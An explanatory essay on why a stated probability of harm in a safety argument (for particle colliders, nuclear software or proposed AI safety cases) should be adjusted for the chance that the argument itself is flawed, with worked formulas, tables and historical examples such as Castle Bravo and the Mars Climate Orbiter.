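# Accounting for the chance that an AI safety argument is itself flawed

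## What a safety argument claims and what it takes for granted

A safety argument is reasoning meant to show that a system will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it only with a stated low probability. Engineers write such arguments for aircraft and nuclear power plants, physicists have written them for particle colliders, and some AI researchers want developers to write them for advanced AI. The argument may be a mathematical proof, a calculation, an interpretation of test results, or a mixture of these. Someone has to decide how much to rely on it, and the people who wrote it can be wrong.

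Suppose a company wants to release a new AI system, and its safety team has written a report that puts the probability of the system causing a catastrophe at one in a billion. Even if the team is competent and an outside reader finds no mistake in the report, the reader should not simply adopt that figure. The team worked out how likely the catastrophe is if its argument is sound, and it might have missed something. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses a report with the same figure and calls it naive to adopt that figure as the probability of catastrophe.

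The AI report is imaginary, but people do ask for such figures. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged companies that build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to calculate the probability of losing control over it. He said, in remarks reported by PC Gamer, that feeling good about the system is not enough.

### A shuttle in a business park

The basic terms are easier to grasp with a system small enough to check by hand. A driverless shuttle carries staff round a business park at 5 metres per second. Its control program has one safety rule, which is to brake and stay stopped whenever the sensor detects a person within 8 metres. The harm to rule out is the shuttle driving into someone.

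A *specification* is the formal statement of what counts as safe. For the shuttle, it could be that at every moment either the shuttle's speed is zero or the gap to the nearest person is greater than zero. A *world model* is the formal description of the system's surroundings. Here it contains four assumptions: nobody in the park moves faster than 3 metres per second, the brakes take a fifth of a second to engage, they then slow the shuttle by 5 metres per second every second, and the sensor detects everyone within range.

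A *proof* is a chain of steps, each of which follows by fixed rules from the premises or from earlier steps, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The proof for the shuttle is short. The shuttle rolls 1 metre before the brakes engage and another 2.5 metres while braking, and the whole stop takes 1.2 seconds. In that time, a person running straight at it covers at most 3.6 metres. Together they close at most 7.1 of the 8 metres between them, so the shuttle stops with at least 0.9 metres to spare. The *verifier* is the person or program that checks that the system meets the specification under the world model. A person can check the shuttle's proof by hand, but for serious software the verifier is usually another program.

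*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds an approach to AI safety from a specification, a world model and a verifier. One of its examples is a self-driving car, for which the specification is a ranked book of driving rules. The world model has to cover other road users and how they behave, the road layout, the time of day and the weather, and the designers would have to learn some of it from data. The paper also calls for monitors in the car that check, during the drive, whether the world model's assumptions still hold.

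The monitors are there because the proof guarantees nothing once an assumption fails. If wet leaves on the road reduce the shuttle's deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the same calculation gives a closing distance of more than 15 metres, so the 8-metre rule is no longer enough. A child could also step out from behind a parked van 4 metres ahead, where the sensor could not have seen her. The proof's arithmetic is still correct in both cases, but it assumes a dry park with clear sight lines. An emergency stop could also injure a standing passenger by throwing them to the floor, and the shuttle would still have met its specification, because the specification doesn't cover passengers.

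A safety argument is *sound* when its premises are adequate to the real case and its reasoning is correct. "Adequate" is weaker than "true". Ord and colleagues call a theory or model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose demands. Newton's mechanics is not strictly true, but it is adequate for calculating a shuttle's braking distance (though not for the orbits of electrons). Likewise, the premise that human beings have a top speed of 3 metres per second is not strictly true, but it is adequate if the people who actually walk through the park stay below that speed.

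An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. The shuttle may drive on wet leaves for years without hitting anyone, because nobody happens to run in front of it. But the company has lost its reason for thinking the shuttle is safe.

Often perfect safety can't be proved, and the best available result is a *harm bound*, a computed upper limit on the probability that a system causes a specified harm. Suppose the shuttle has two sensors, a camera and a laser scanner, and each fails to detect an approaching person at most once in 10,000 approaches. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the same person at most once in 100 million approaches. With 10,000 approaches a year, the chance of any such double miss in a year is at most 1 in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this multiplication for redundant parts as standard safety engineering, also on the condition that the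 failures are independent. If thick fog blinded both sensors at once, that condition would fail and the calculation would no longer be justified, but the figure itself would not show this.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any strategy for making AI safe, not just formal methods, has to rely on some beliefs about the real world, and that these could be wrong. Building a world model at least involves writing those beliefs down.

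### Probability on a condition

The one-in-a-billion figure is a *conditional probability*, which is a probability counted within a selected group of cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use the example of a weather forecaster whose promises of sun fail one time in 20. An invented record of 1,000 days shows how the counting goes:

| | Day turns out sunny | Day turns out dull | Total |
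|---|---|---|---|
| She forecast sun | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| She forecast no sun | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 days in the record, 560 were dull, so a day picked at random has a 56% chance of being dull. If the day is picked only from the 400 for which she forecast sun, 20 of which were dull, the chance is 5%. Both percentages are correct, but they are calculated over different groups of days. Mathematicians write the 5% as P(dull | sun forecast) and read the upright bar as "given".

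For the AI report, let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The safety team's stated probability of one in a billion is P(X | A). The reader has to decide about the release based on P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues remark that among a billion safety reports that all look as watertight as this one, many are likely to have hidden flaws. The one-in-a-billion rate of catastrophe applies only to the sound reports. The safety team has given no rate for the flawed ones, and it could be close to zero or high. A reader with a single report doesn't know which kind it is. To get from P(X | A) to P(X), she also needs the chance that the argument is flawed, the chance of harm if it is, and a formula that combines them.

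A safety team can only partly correct its reported number for its own mistakes. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can allow for the failure of one of its parts, for example by reaching the same conclusion along two separate routes. But the corrected number would come from a longer argument, which might also be flawed. Allowing for this requires a further argument about the reliability of the whole.

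Current work on *safety cases* makes the same distinction between a claim and the trust it deserves. A safety case is a structured, documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Barrett and colleagues separate the probability stated in a claim from the confidence that the supporting argument deserves, and they describe a choice developers face between the two. A developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all, but it is hard to have much confidence in such a strong claim. Or it can claim only that the probability of damage above some sum is below some percentage, and the argument for that weaker claim may deserve more confidence. A reader who looks only at the claims will prefer the safety case with the stronger one, which may well be a mistake.

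### The collider reports

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked this out in response to a series of reports on whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, not with AI in mind. All three were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity as a whole.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, some people feared that it might make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. They feared that a strangelet with the wrong electric charge would absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet. The usual reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

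Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in that reply. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and would almost certainly break up in its next collisions. A collider, where two beams meet head on, might produce one nearly at rest, and a slow strangelet could survive. So they considered the rare cases where two cosmic rays meet head on in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers know roughly how many supernovae occur, and that count limits how often strangelets can arise. Using pessimistic values at each step, they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Ord and colleagues express this result as a probability of less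 than two in a billion per year of operation, which is about the figure in the imaginary AI report.

The tiny number in the report depended on the abundance of lead nuclei in cosmic rays, the strength of the galaxy's magnetic field, the behaviour of a star with a strangelet inside it, and much else. Pessimistic values protect a calculation against errors in those quantities, but not against a consideration that nobody thought of, which was the problem with the earlier argument from the Moon.

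Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined the same question in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They held that theory alone was enough to exclude a safety problem with confidence, but granted that their ability to predict complicated phenomena from the theory was imperfect. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a critical paper on these estimates, says that one version of their report also acknowledged that every bound drawn from observation might fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties. A reader given only the numerical bound would not see that condition.

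The dispute resumed, and drew much more attention, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. A panel of independent experts had declared the LHC safe in 2003. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the affair, questions from journalists and the public led CERN's management to set up a new group in 2007. In the group's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, published in June 2008, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already caused as many collisions on Earth, at the LHC's energy or higher, as about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes would. They repeated the 2003 verdict that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC", without putting a number on the risk. In the notation above, such a verdict amounts to P(X | A) = 0. Ord and colleagues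 observe that even a claim that something is impossible holds only if the beliefs behind it are correct.

In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) went to court in Hawaii and to the European Court of Human Rights to stop it. That April, Ord argued on an ethics blog that most of the published risk estimates assumed known physics, although physicists build such machines to find out where known physics fails. Sandberg repeated the point in his own blog post, *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), and added that it was unclear what the right kind of estimate would look like. In July, at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano presented the findings of the new safety report, which he had co-written, and Ord gave a talk on how much certainty such findings could support. Ronald Bailey, who covered the meeting in Reason's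 *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, describes Mangano objecting furiously. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's paper circulated from 2008, and the final version, *Probing the Improbable*, came out in the *Journal of Risk Research* in March 2010. *Probing the Improbable* applies the point to any risk where the stated probability is very low and the stakes are very high.

### Two claims about AI

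AI researchers have proposed safety arguments that can be treated the same way. The older proposal is a proof of Friendliness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the name *Friendly AI* for an advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humans and stay that way as it modifies itself. He hoped that such an AI could prove each rewrite of itself correct. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) says that such proofs can increase confidence but never give certainty.

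The newer proposal, part of the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, is to compute a harm bound, an upper limit on the probability that a given action by an AI leads to harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) works out a version in which a program weighs many candidate theories of the world against the data so far and computes the bound from them. The paper proves that the bound holds with a probability as close to certainty as the user wants, provided that the true theory is among the candidates and the program does not discard theories too readily.

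## How doubt about the argument changes the probability of harm

The reader of the imaginary AI report has to estimate the two missing numbers herself. The *flaw probability*, P(not A), is the chance that the argument is unsound. The *harm if flawed*, P(X | not A), is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

For a catastrophe to happen despite a sound argument, the argument has to be sound and the catastrophe has to happen anyway, so the probability is P(X | A) × P(A). By the same reasoning, a catastrophe with a flawed argument has probability P(X | not A) × P(not A). No argument is both sound and flawed, so the two probabilities add up:

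P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

This is the law of total probability. Ord and colleagues apply it to a report that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. They also suppose that catastrophe is very unlikely even if the argument is flawed, with a probability of one in a thousand in that case.

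Out of a billion such reports, a million would be flawed, and one in a thousand of those, or 1,000 reports, would end in catastrophe. The other 999 million would be sound and, at one in a billion each, would add about one more catastrophe. The total is roughly 1,001 catastrophes in a billion reports, or just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the stated probability. If a catastrophe happens, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed.

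Both one-in-a-thousand values, for the probability of a flaw and the probability of harm if there is one, are assumed. Published error rates suggest that the probability of a flaw is often higher, and the probability of harm given a flaw is even harder to estimate. But even rough values show how large the correction for a possible flaw can be.

### When the doubt matters

The same two thousandths have very different effects on different stated probabilities:

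| Stated probability, per million | Probability of harm with doubt included, per million | Share of it from flawed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 99,901 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10.99 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.001 (one in a billion) | 1.001 | 99.9% |
| 0 (impossible) | 1 | 100% |

The possibility of a flawed argument accounts for most of the risk when the stated probability of harm is lower than the probability of a flaw multiplied by the probability of harm if the argument is flawed. That product is one in a million here, so doubt about the argument hardly changes a stated risk of 10%. Ord and colleagues illustrate this by adding 0.001 percentage points to a large and a small risk. The large risk rises from 10% to 10.001%, while the small one doubles from 0.001% to 0.002%.

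In the table, the 10% risk actually falls a little. The formula can be rearranged to show why:

P(X) = P(X | A) + P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

To account for a possible flaw in the argument, the reader can average the argument's stated probability of harm with the probability of harm if the argument is flawed, weighting the second by the probability of a flaw. Doubt raises her estimate if the second probability is higher than the first, and lowers it if it is lower. For example, if the stated probability is 10%, the probability of harm given a flaw is 0.1%, and the probability of a flaw is also 0.1%, her estimate falls only slightly, to about 9.99%.

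The correction is usually tiny in absolute terms, so whether it matters also depends on the stakes. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). Ord and colleagues think this risk deserves attention, but an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not.

### A floor and a ceiling

Whatever the safety team's own number is, the total can't be smaller than the part that comes from flawed arguments:

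P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) P(not A)

Improving the stated probability cannot lower the probability of catastrophe below this floor. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below one in 10^40 in his Oxford talk. (Mangano was giving the chance that a certain white dwarf star would have survived if physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes.) Suppose the AI safety team revised its figure from one in a billion to one in 10^40. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw both stayed at one in a thousand, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million. To lower it further, the team would have to make a flaw less likely or show that a flaw would be less dangerous.

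There is also a ceiling, which is useful to a reader who has no idea what the harm if flawed might be. She can assume the worst and set it at 1, so that every flaw leads to catastrophe. If x is the flaw probability and y the stated bound, the formula becomes

P(X) ≤ y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

For the AI report, this is just over one in a thousand. So without any view on how likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed, she knows only that the overall probability of catastrophe is between about one in a billion and one in a thousand.

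*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives the same expression for an engineering problem. An expert can say only that he is confident, with remaining doubt x, that a system's probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when it has to act) is below y. The most pessimistic belief compatible with this statement assigns probability 1 − x to a failure probability of exactly y, and probability x to a system that fails every time. The weighted average is x + y − xy. Here x is the probability that the expert's claim is false. A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion, so using the probability of a flaw for x is, if anything, more pessimistic.

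Bishop and colleagues were thinking of the licensing of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. Its emergency shutdown software originally needed a failure probability no worse than one in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that people were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, so they could claim one in 1,000 and treat it as true. The formula allows this on prior belief alone only if they were 99.91% confident of the stronger figure. In general, nobody can claim a failure probability smaller than the doubt x in this way, so an expert with a 1% doubt can't get below 1%, even if y is one in a trillion.

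Bishop and colleagues consider this bound too conservative to be useful in practice before anyone has seen the system work. It improves quickly afterwards. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.05% can at first claim only a bound of 1.05%. This falls to 0.3% after one successful demand and to 0.057% after 50. A single success rules out a system that always fails, which is the possibility that made the initial bound so high. But the demands have to be representative of real use, and someone has to notice every failure. The reader of the AI report has to decide before any such record exists.

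*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) rejects the charge of pessimism more firmly. It calls the complaint misguided because such a method is only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow, so anyone who wants a lower number has to justify it.

Johnson takes error rates of one in 10 and one in 100 from other scientific work and concludes that the "total ceiling on risk" for the LHC consists mostly of the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. He adds that a flawed assessment would not mean that the collider is dangerous. The ceiling is therefore an upper limit, and reading it as an estimate would misrepresent him as claiming that the LHC has a 1% to 10% chance of destroying the Earth.

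### Running the formula backwards

The probability of harm if a safety argument is flawed is very hard to estimate, so for the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues ask how small that probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable.

Destroying the Earth would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, so they equate a probability P(X) of doing so with 6.5 billion × P(X) expected deaths. For illustration, they set the acceptable limit at 1,000 expected deaths, which gives a maximum P(X) of about 1.5 in 10 million. P(X) is at least the probability that the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability of harm if it is, so that product must not exceed 1.5 in 10 million either.

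Ord and colleagues then grant the LHC's defenders a flaw probability of one in 10,000, although they think it would be very bold to go much below one in 1,000. This means that only one in 10,000 independent arguments that look as good as this one contains a serious error. Someone who accepts the limit of 1.5 in 10 million must then believe that, if the safety report were wrong, the chance of disaster would still be at most 0.15% (1.5 in 10 million divided by one in 10,000). Ord and colleagues think it too bold to believe this without a substantive argument, and they didn't find one in the report.

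The threshold moves with the inputs:

| Acceptable expected deaths | Flaw probability | Harm if flawed must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00015% |

The calculation also leaves out the loss of all future generations, which Ord and colleagues say may be the greatest part of the harm. Counting it would lower the threshold further. Ord and colleagues avoid the dispute over whether people should be more averse to a risk than its expected loss suggests by arguing that, on either view, a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss.

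None of this shows that the LHC exceeded the limit. A physicist might have reasons independent of the safety report for thinking that a black hole that destroys the Earth is far less likely than 1 in 650, and so be happy to switch the machine on. Ord and colleagues can fairly ask her to give those reasons, since the decision depends on them. They wanted further work on both probabilities, on the acceptable death toll and on the value of future generations, and they thought physicists could not do it alone.

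### A flawed argument can have a true conclusion

Someone can justifiably be more confident in a conclusion than in the reasoning behind it, although people sometimes sum all this up by saying otherwise.

Suppose someone has a perfect proof that a system is safe, "perfect" in the sense that harm is impossible if the proof is sound. She is 99% confident that it is sound. She also thinks that, if it isn't, the system has a 90% chance of being safe anyway, as the shuttle on wet leaves may never meet anyone who runs in front of it. Her confidence in safety is

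0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999

So she is 99% confident in the proof and 99.9% confident in its conclusion. The proof alone supports 99 percentage points of that, and the other 0.9 come from her reasons for thinking the system would probably be safe even without a valid proof. The slogan correctly limits how much confidence the argument can support by itself. It correctly limits her total confidence only if every flaw leads to harm, which is the worst case that gave the ceiling on risk.

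Logicians have a general result that points the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents a theorem, first established by Suppes in 1966, about *valid* arguments, meaning those whose conclusion must be true if all the premises are. The uncertainty of the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If the engineers have a 1% doubt about each of the four assumptions in the shuttle's world model, and no other doubts, they should have at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. They must be at least 96% confident, and they may be more confident than that. Doubt about premises therefore puts a floor under confidence in the conclusion. (The theorem takes the validity of the reasoning for granted. If the engineers might have made a slip in the algebra, they have to add that doubt to the sum.)

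Aircraft software is a good example, because there the harm if flawed grows with use. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the probability p that a program has no faults of the kind that could cause a serious failure. A program without such faults never fails in this way. If a faulty program fails on any one flight with probability q, the chance of getting through n flights without a failure is

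p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The first term doesn't depend on n, so with p at 99%, the chance of a failure-free record is at least 99% for any number of flights.

How much the second term adds depends on the number of flights. Suppose a faulty program would fail once in a million flights. Over 100,000 flights, it has about a 90% chance of never failing, so the total is 99.9%, as with the proof above. Rushby and colleagues mention that the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights. Over that many, the faulty program would almost certainly fail at least once, so the total would fall back to 99% and the slogan would be nearly true.

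Some methods for scoring safety cases count only what the argument supports. Barrett and colleagues compare two ways of combining confidence in the separate claims of an AI safety case. One adds up the doubts, and the other multiplies the confidences. To reach 95% confidence overall, every claim needs at least 95%, and if one has exactly 95%, all the others must be certain. With ten equally trusted claims, each would need about 99.5%. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be extremely hard to reach for any of the claims in their example, which argues that an AI cannot carry out cyberattacks.

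If confidence in each of the ten claims were 95% instead, multiplying would give about 60% overall, and adding up the doubts would give 50%. A regulator might well reject such a safety case. But these figures don't mean the system has a 40% or 50% chance of causing harm, because they don't show what happens when a claim fails.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point for a wider audience in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines an election forecaster's model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, which is the confidence internal to the model. A reader's own confidence, external to the model, should be much lower even if she has no other information, because political scientists get confused and programmers write bugs more often than once in a billion times. In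 the notation used here, the internal confidence is the probability conditional on A, and the external confidence is the unconditional probability.

Alexander was responding to an online discussion of the LHC in which people used cosmic-ray arguments to put the risk as low as one in 10^25. He objected that someone who is only 99% sure an argument is sound can use it to lower her probability of disaster by a factor of at most 100, not 10^20.

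The factor of a hundred follows from the floor, assuming she would return to her original estimate if the argument turned out to be flawed. Suppose she put the probability of disaster at one in 1,000 before hearing the argument, and is 99% sure that the argument is sound. The floor is then 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000, so the argument can lower her estimate at most a hundredfold, even if it shows disaster to be impossible. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, the greatest possible reduction is a thousandfold.

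The added assumption is that, if the argument is flawed, the probability of harm equals the probability she started with. This won't always be right. Some flaws are themselves evidence of danger. If the shuttle's engineers discover that their braking calculation fails on wet leaves, they have reason to be more worried than before they did any calculation. Other flaws, such as a slip in an intermediate figure, may have no bearing on the danger. She may also have a second argument, with different weaknesses, that reduces the probability further.

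Alexander's rule limits how much one argument can change a person's estimate of the probability of harm, so the final estimate depends on the starting one. For someone who starts at one in a million, 99% trust in the argument could lower the estimate to one in 100 million. That is still far higher than one in 10^25, but it may be low enough for the decision at hand.

Extreme internal figures can also depend heavily on small differences in assumptions. A commenter under the post discusses a model of the chance that an election ends in a tie. If each voter is equally likely to choose either candidate, the chance is 0.00006. If the split is 49.9% to 50.1%, the chance is about one in 10^90. Anyone who quotes the smaller figure is assuming an exact split that they cannot check in advance.

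### Whether errors cut both ways

One objection is that a flaw in the safety team's argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than one in a billion as that it is higher. Perhaps the two possibilities cancel out, and the reader can keep the team's number.

Ord and colleagues concede that the objection would succeed for an arbitrary estimate. They reply that when the stated probability is one in a billion, almost any value for the probability of harm if the argument is flawed will be higher, so the doubt raises the total. The doubt lowers the total for an event with a stated probability close to 1.

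In the comments under Alexander's post, one reader makes much the same point about the election forecast, which could be far too high but only slightly too low. Another replies that this depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the odds by ten, an estimate can be wrong by any distance in either direction. That is true, but the asymmetry still matters for expected deaths, which depend on the probability itself and not on its logarithm. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be a thousand times higher or a thousand times lower than the stated one in a billion, so that the errors are symmetric on the logarithmic scale. The average of one in a million and one in a trillion is about one in two million, which is 500 times the stated probability.

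Alexander replies instead that the less a reader trusts an argument, the less it should move her from the probability she held before. In an election between two candidates she starts near 50%, so a flaw in the model moves her back towards 50%. He gives the example of a hallucinating person who reports an angel's message that the incumbent has 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. She would not reason that the figure is as likely to be too low as too high and therefore adopt it.

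He allows one exception. In a fair lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and a reader should keep that estimate even if she may have misunderstood how lotteries work. The draw might be fixed, but she has no more reason to think somebody fixed it for Bob than for anyone else. Her starting probability was already one in a billion, so her doubt doesn't change the estimate. Ord and colleagues likewise accept that people can sometimes get very small probabilities right, and cite Yudkowsky's remark that otherwise nobody could run a lottery.

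However, the exception holds only for flaws that treat all the players alike and leave the number of winners and players unchanged. Alexander notes that the commissioner might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, it is probably more likely than one in a billion and makes up most of Bob's chance of winning. A commenter adds that the reader may have misheard "million" as "billion".

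A more serious problem for Alexander's reply is that starting probabilities can be extreme in other cases too. One commenter applies this to the LHC. As he describes the physics, the reason to think the collider might make microscopic black holes comes from string theory, which also predicts that they would evaporate at once. If string theory is wrong, we lose the reason to expect black holes to form as well as the reason to expect them to evaporate. The collider would then be safer than the safety argument implied.

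If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of harm given a flaw must be below about one in a million for the total probability of harm to stay within twice the stated one in a billion. That second probability has to account for every way the argument could be wrong, including mistakes unrelated to string theory.

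## The places where a safety argument can fail

To estimate the chance that the argument in the imaginary AI report is flawed, its reader has to know where flaws can arise. Ord and colleagues divide a scientific risk argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. Such an argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate and the calculation is correct.

Suppose astronomers want to know the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. Their theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, which is too general to answer the question alone. To get a model, they add the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved and decide what to leave out, such as the asteroid's inner structure or the pull of the other planets. Then they calculate the probability of an impact from the model. Ord and colleagues use "theory" broadly, to include a field's background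 assumptions and accepted ways of working.

Let T mean that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. Then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The middle factor is the chance that the model is adequate given that the theory is adequate. The last factor is unconditional because Ord and colleagues assume that people are equally likely to calculate correctly whether or not the premises are adequate. If the three factors were 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the argument would have about a 1.6% chance of being flawed.

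Risk analysts often separate *parameter uncertainty* (doubt about the numbers in a model) from *model uncertainty* (doubt about the model's form). Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it leaves out calculation errors and flaws in the background theory. For example, an analyst could try every plausible mass for an asteroid, repeat this with a rival model, and get a reassuring answer each time because of the same bug in the program.

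Whether a theory or a model is adequate depends on the question. Ord and colleagues give the example of a climate model that predicts only global temperature and rainfall. It may be adequate for some questions, but not for predicting how emissions will affect the well-being of future generations, which depends on local conditions. Likewise, a company that reuses a world model for a new safety claim has to check again whether the model is adequate for that claim.

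### Kelvin, Castle Bravo and the Mars orbiter

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the theory of heat conduction to estimate how long the Earth had taken to cool from a hot start to its present temperature. He arrived at an age of 20 to 40 million years, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and colleagues count this as a failure of theory, since Kelvin could not have known about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

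Others who have studied the case disagree. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* traces the error to Kelvin's assumption about how heat moves inside the Earth, and Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, also calls the neglect of everything except conduction the primary error. John Perry, one of Kelvin's assistants, had suggested that convection or some other process might carry heat through the interior more efficiently. Heat from deep down would then keep the rock near the surface warm, and a much older Earth could show the same steep rise in temperature with depth. On this account, Kelvin's model failed, and a colleague had pointed out the problem. According to *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, Kelvin kept to his estimate for over 50 years against almost unanimous opposition from geologists. These objections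 were available to Kelvin, whereas nobody can check a safety argument against physics that is still unknown.

The Castle Bravo test is a clearer case of a model failing. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* as 6 to 7, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The designers had left out the reaction of lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. According to Ord and colleagues, that reaction supplied most of the energy. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

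Ord and colleagues stress that the designers understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes were high. The predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons reflected uncertainty only about the processes in the model, which did not include the process that mattered most.

Ord and colleagues' example of a calculation error is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow its internal flywheels, and each firing also changed its course slightly. A ground program recorded the thrust in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software expected newton-seconds, so they underestimated these pushes by a factor of 4.45. They planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. Later estimates put the true height at 57 kilometres,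 below the minimum of 80 it needed to survive.

The navigators' model was also wrong. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as they expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the craft's lopsided solar panel, so the unit error added up over many more firings. Staff noticed discrepancies during the spring and summer but reported them only informally. One method of estimating the course repeatedly showed the craft passing closer to the planet than other methods did, and nobody resolved the disagreement.

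### Thirty steps to two in a billion

The bound on the strangelet risk at the RHIC collider came from a much longer argument. Dar and colleagues wanted to put an upper bound on p, the probability that one collision between gold nuclei makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. They estimated how often cosmic rays have produced equivalent collisions in space and how many of the resulting strangelets would end up in a newly formed star. A star of the Sun's mass would contain about 10^16 × p of them.

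A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, and the strangelets had about 10 billion years to gather, so they would destroy about 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars per year in each galaxy. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets added another 2.5 per thousand years, so p must be below 10^-19. With RHIC's planned 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is then below 2 × 10^-9 a year, or two in a billion.

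Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the full argument. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of a calculation or modelling error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the stated bound. Even the chance of error in a single step would far exceed the bound. If the argument has a 0.3% chance of being flawed, that possibility adds less risk than the stated bound only if the chance of harm given a flaw is below about one in 1.5 million. The supernova calculation gives no reason to believe it is that low.

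Depending on where it occurs, an error can weaken a safety bound or remove it altogether. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets slower than a tenth of the speed of light survive collisions with other nuclei. Their bound depends on the cube of this speed, so halving the speed would weaken the bound eightfold. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent calls this assumption apparently the weakest point of the argument. He also points out that the bound would fail altogether if strangelets lasted longer than about a microsecond but less than about a million years. Those made at RHIC could then still destroy the Earth, while nearly all of those made in space would decay before they could destroy a star. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concede a similar point in the revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, but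 add that losing the bound would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely.

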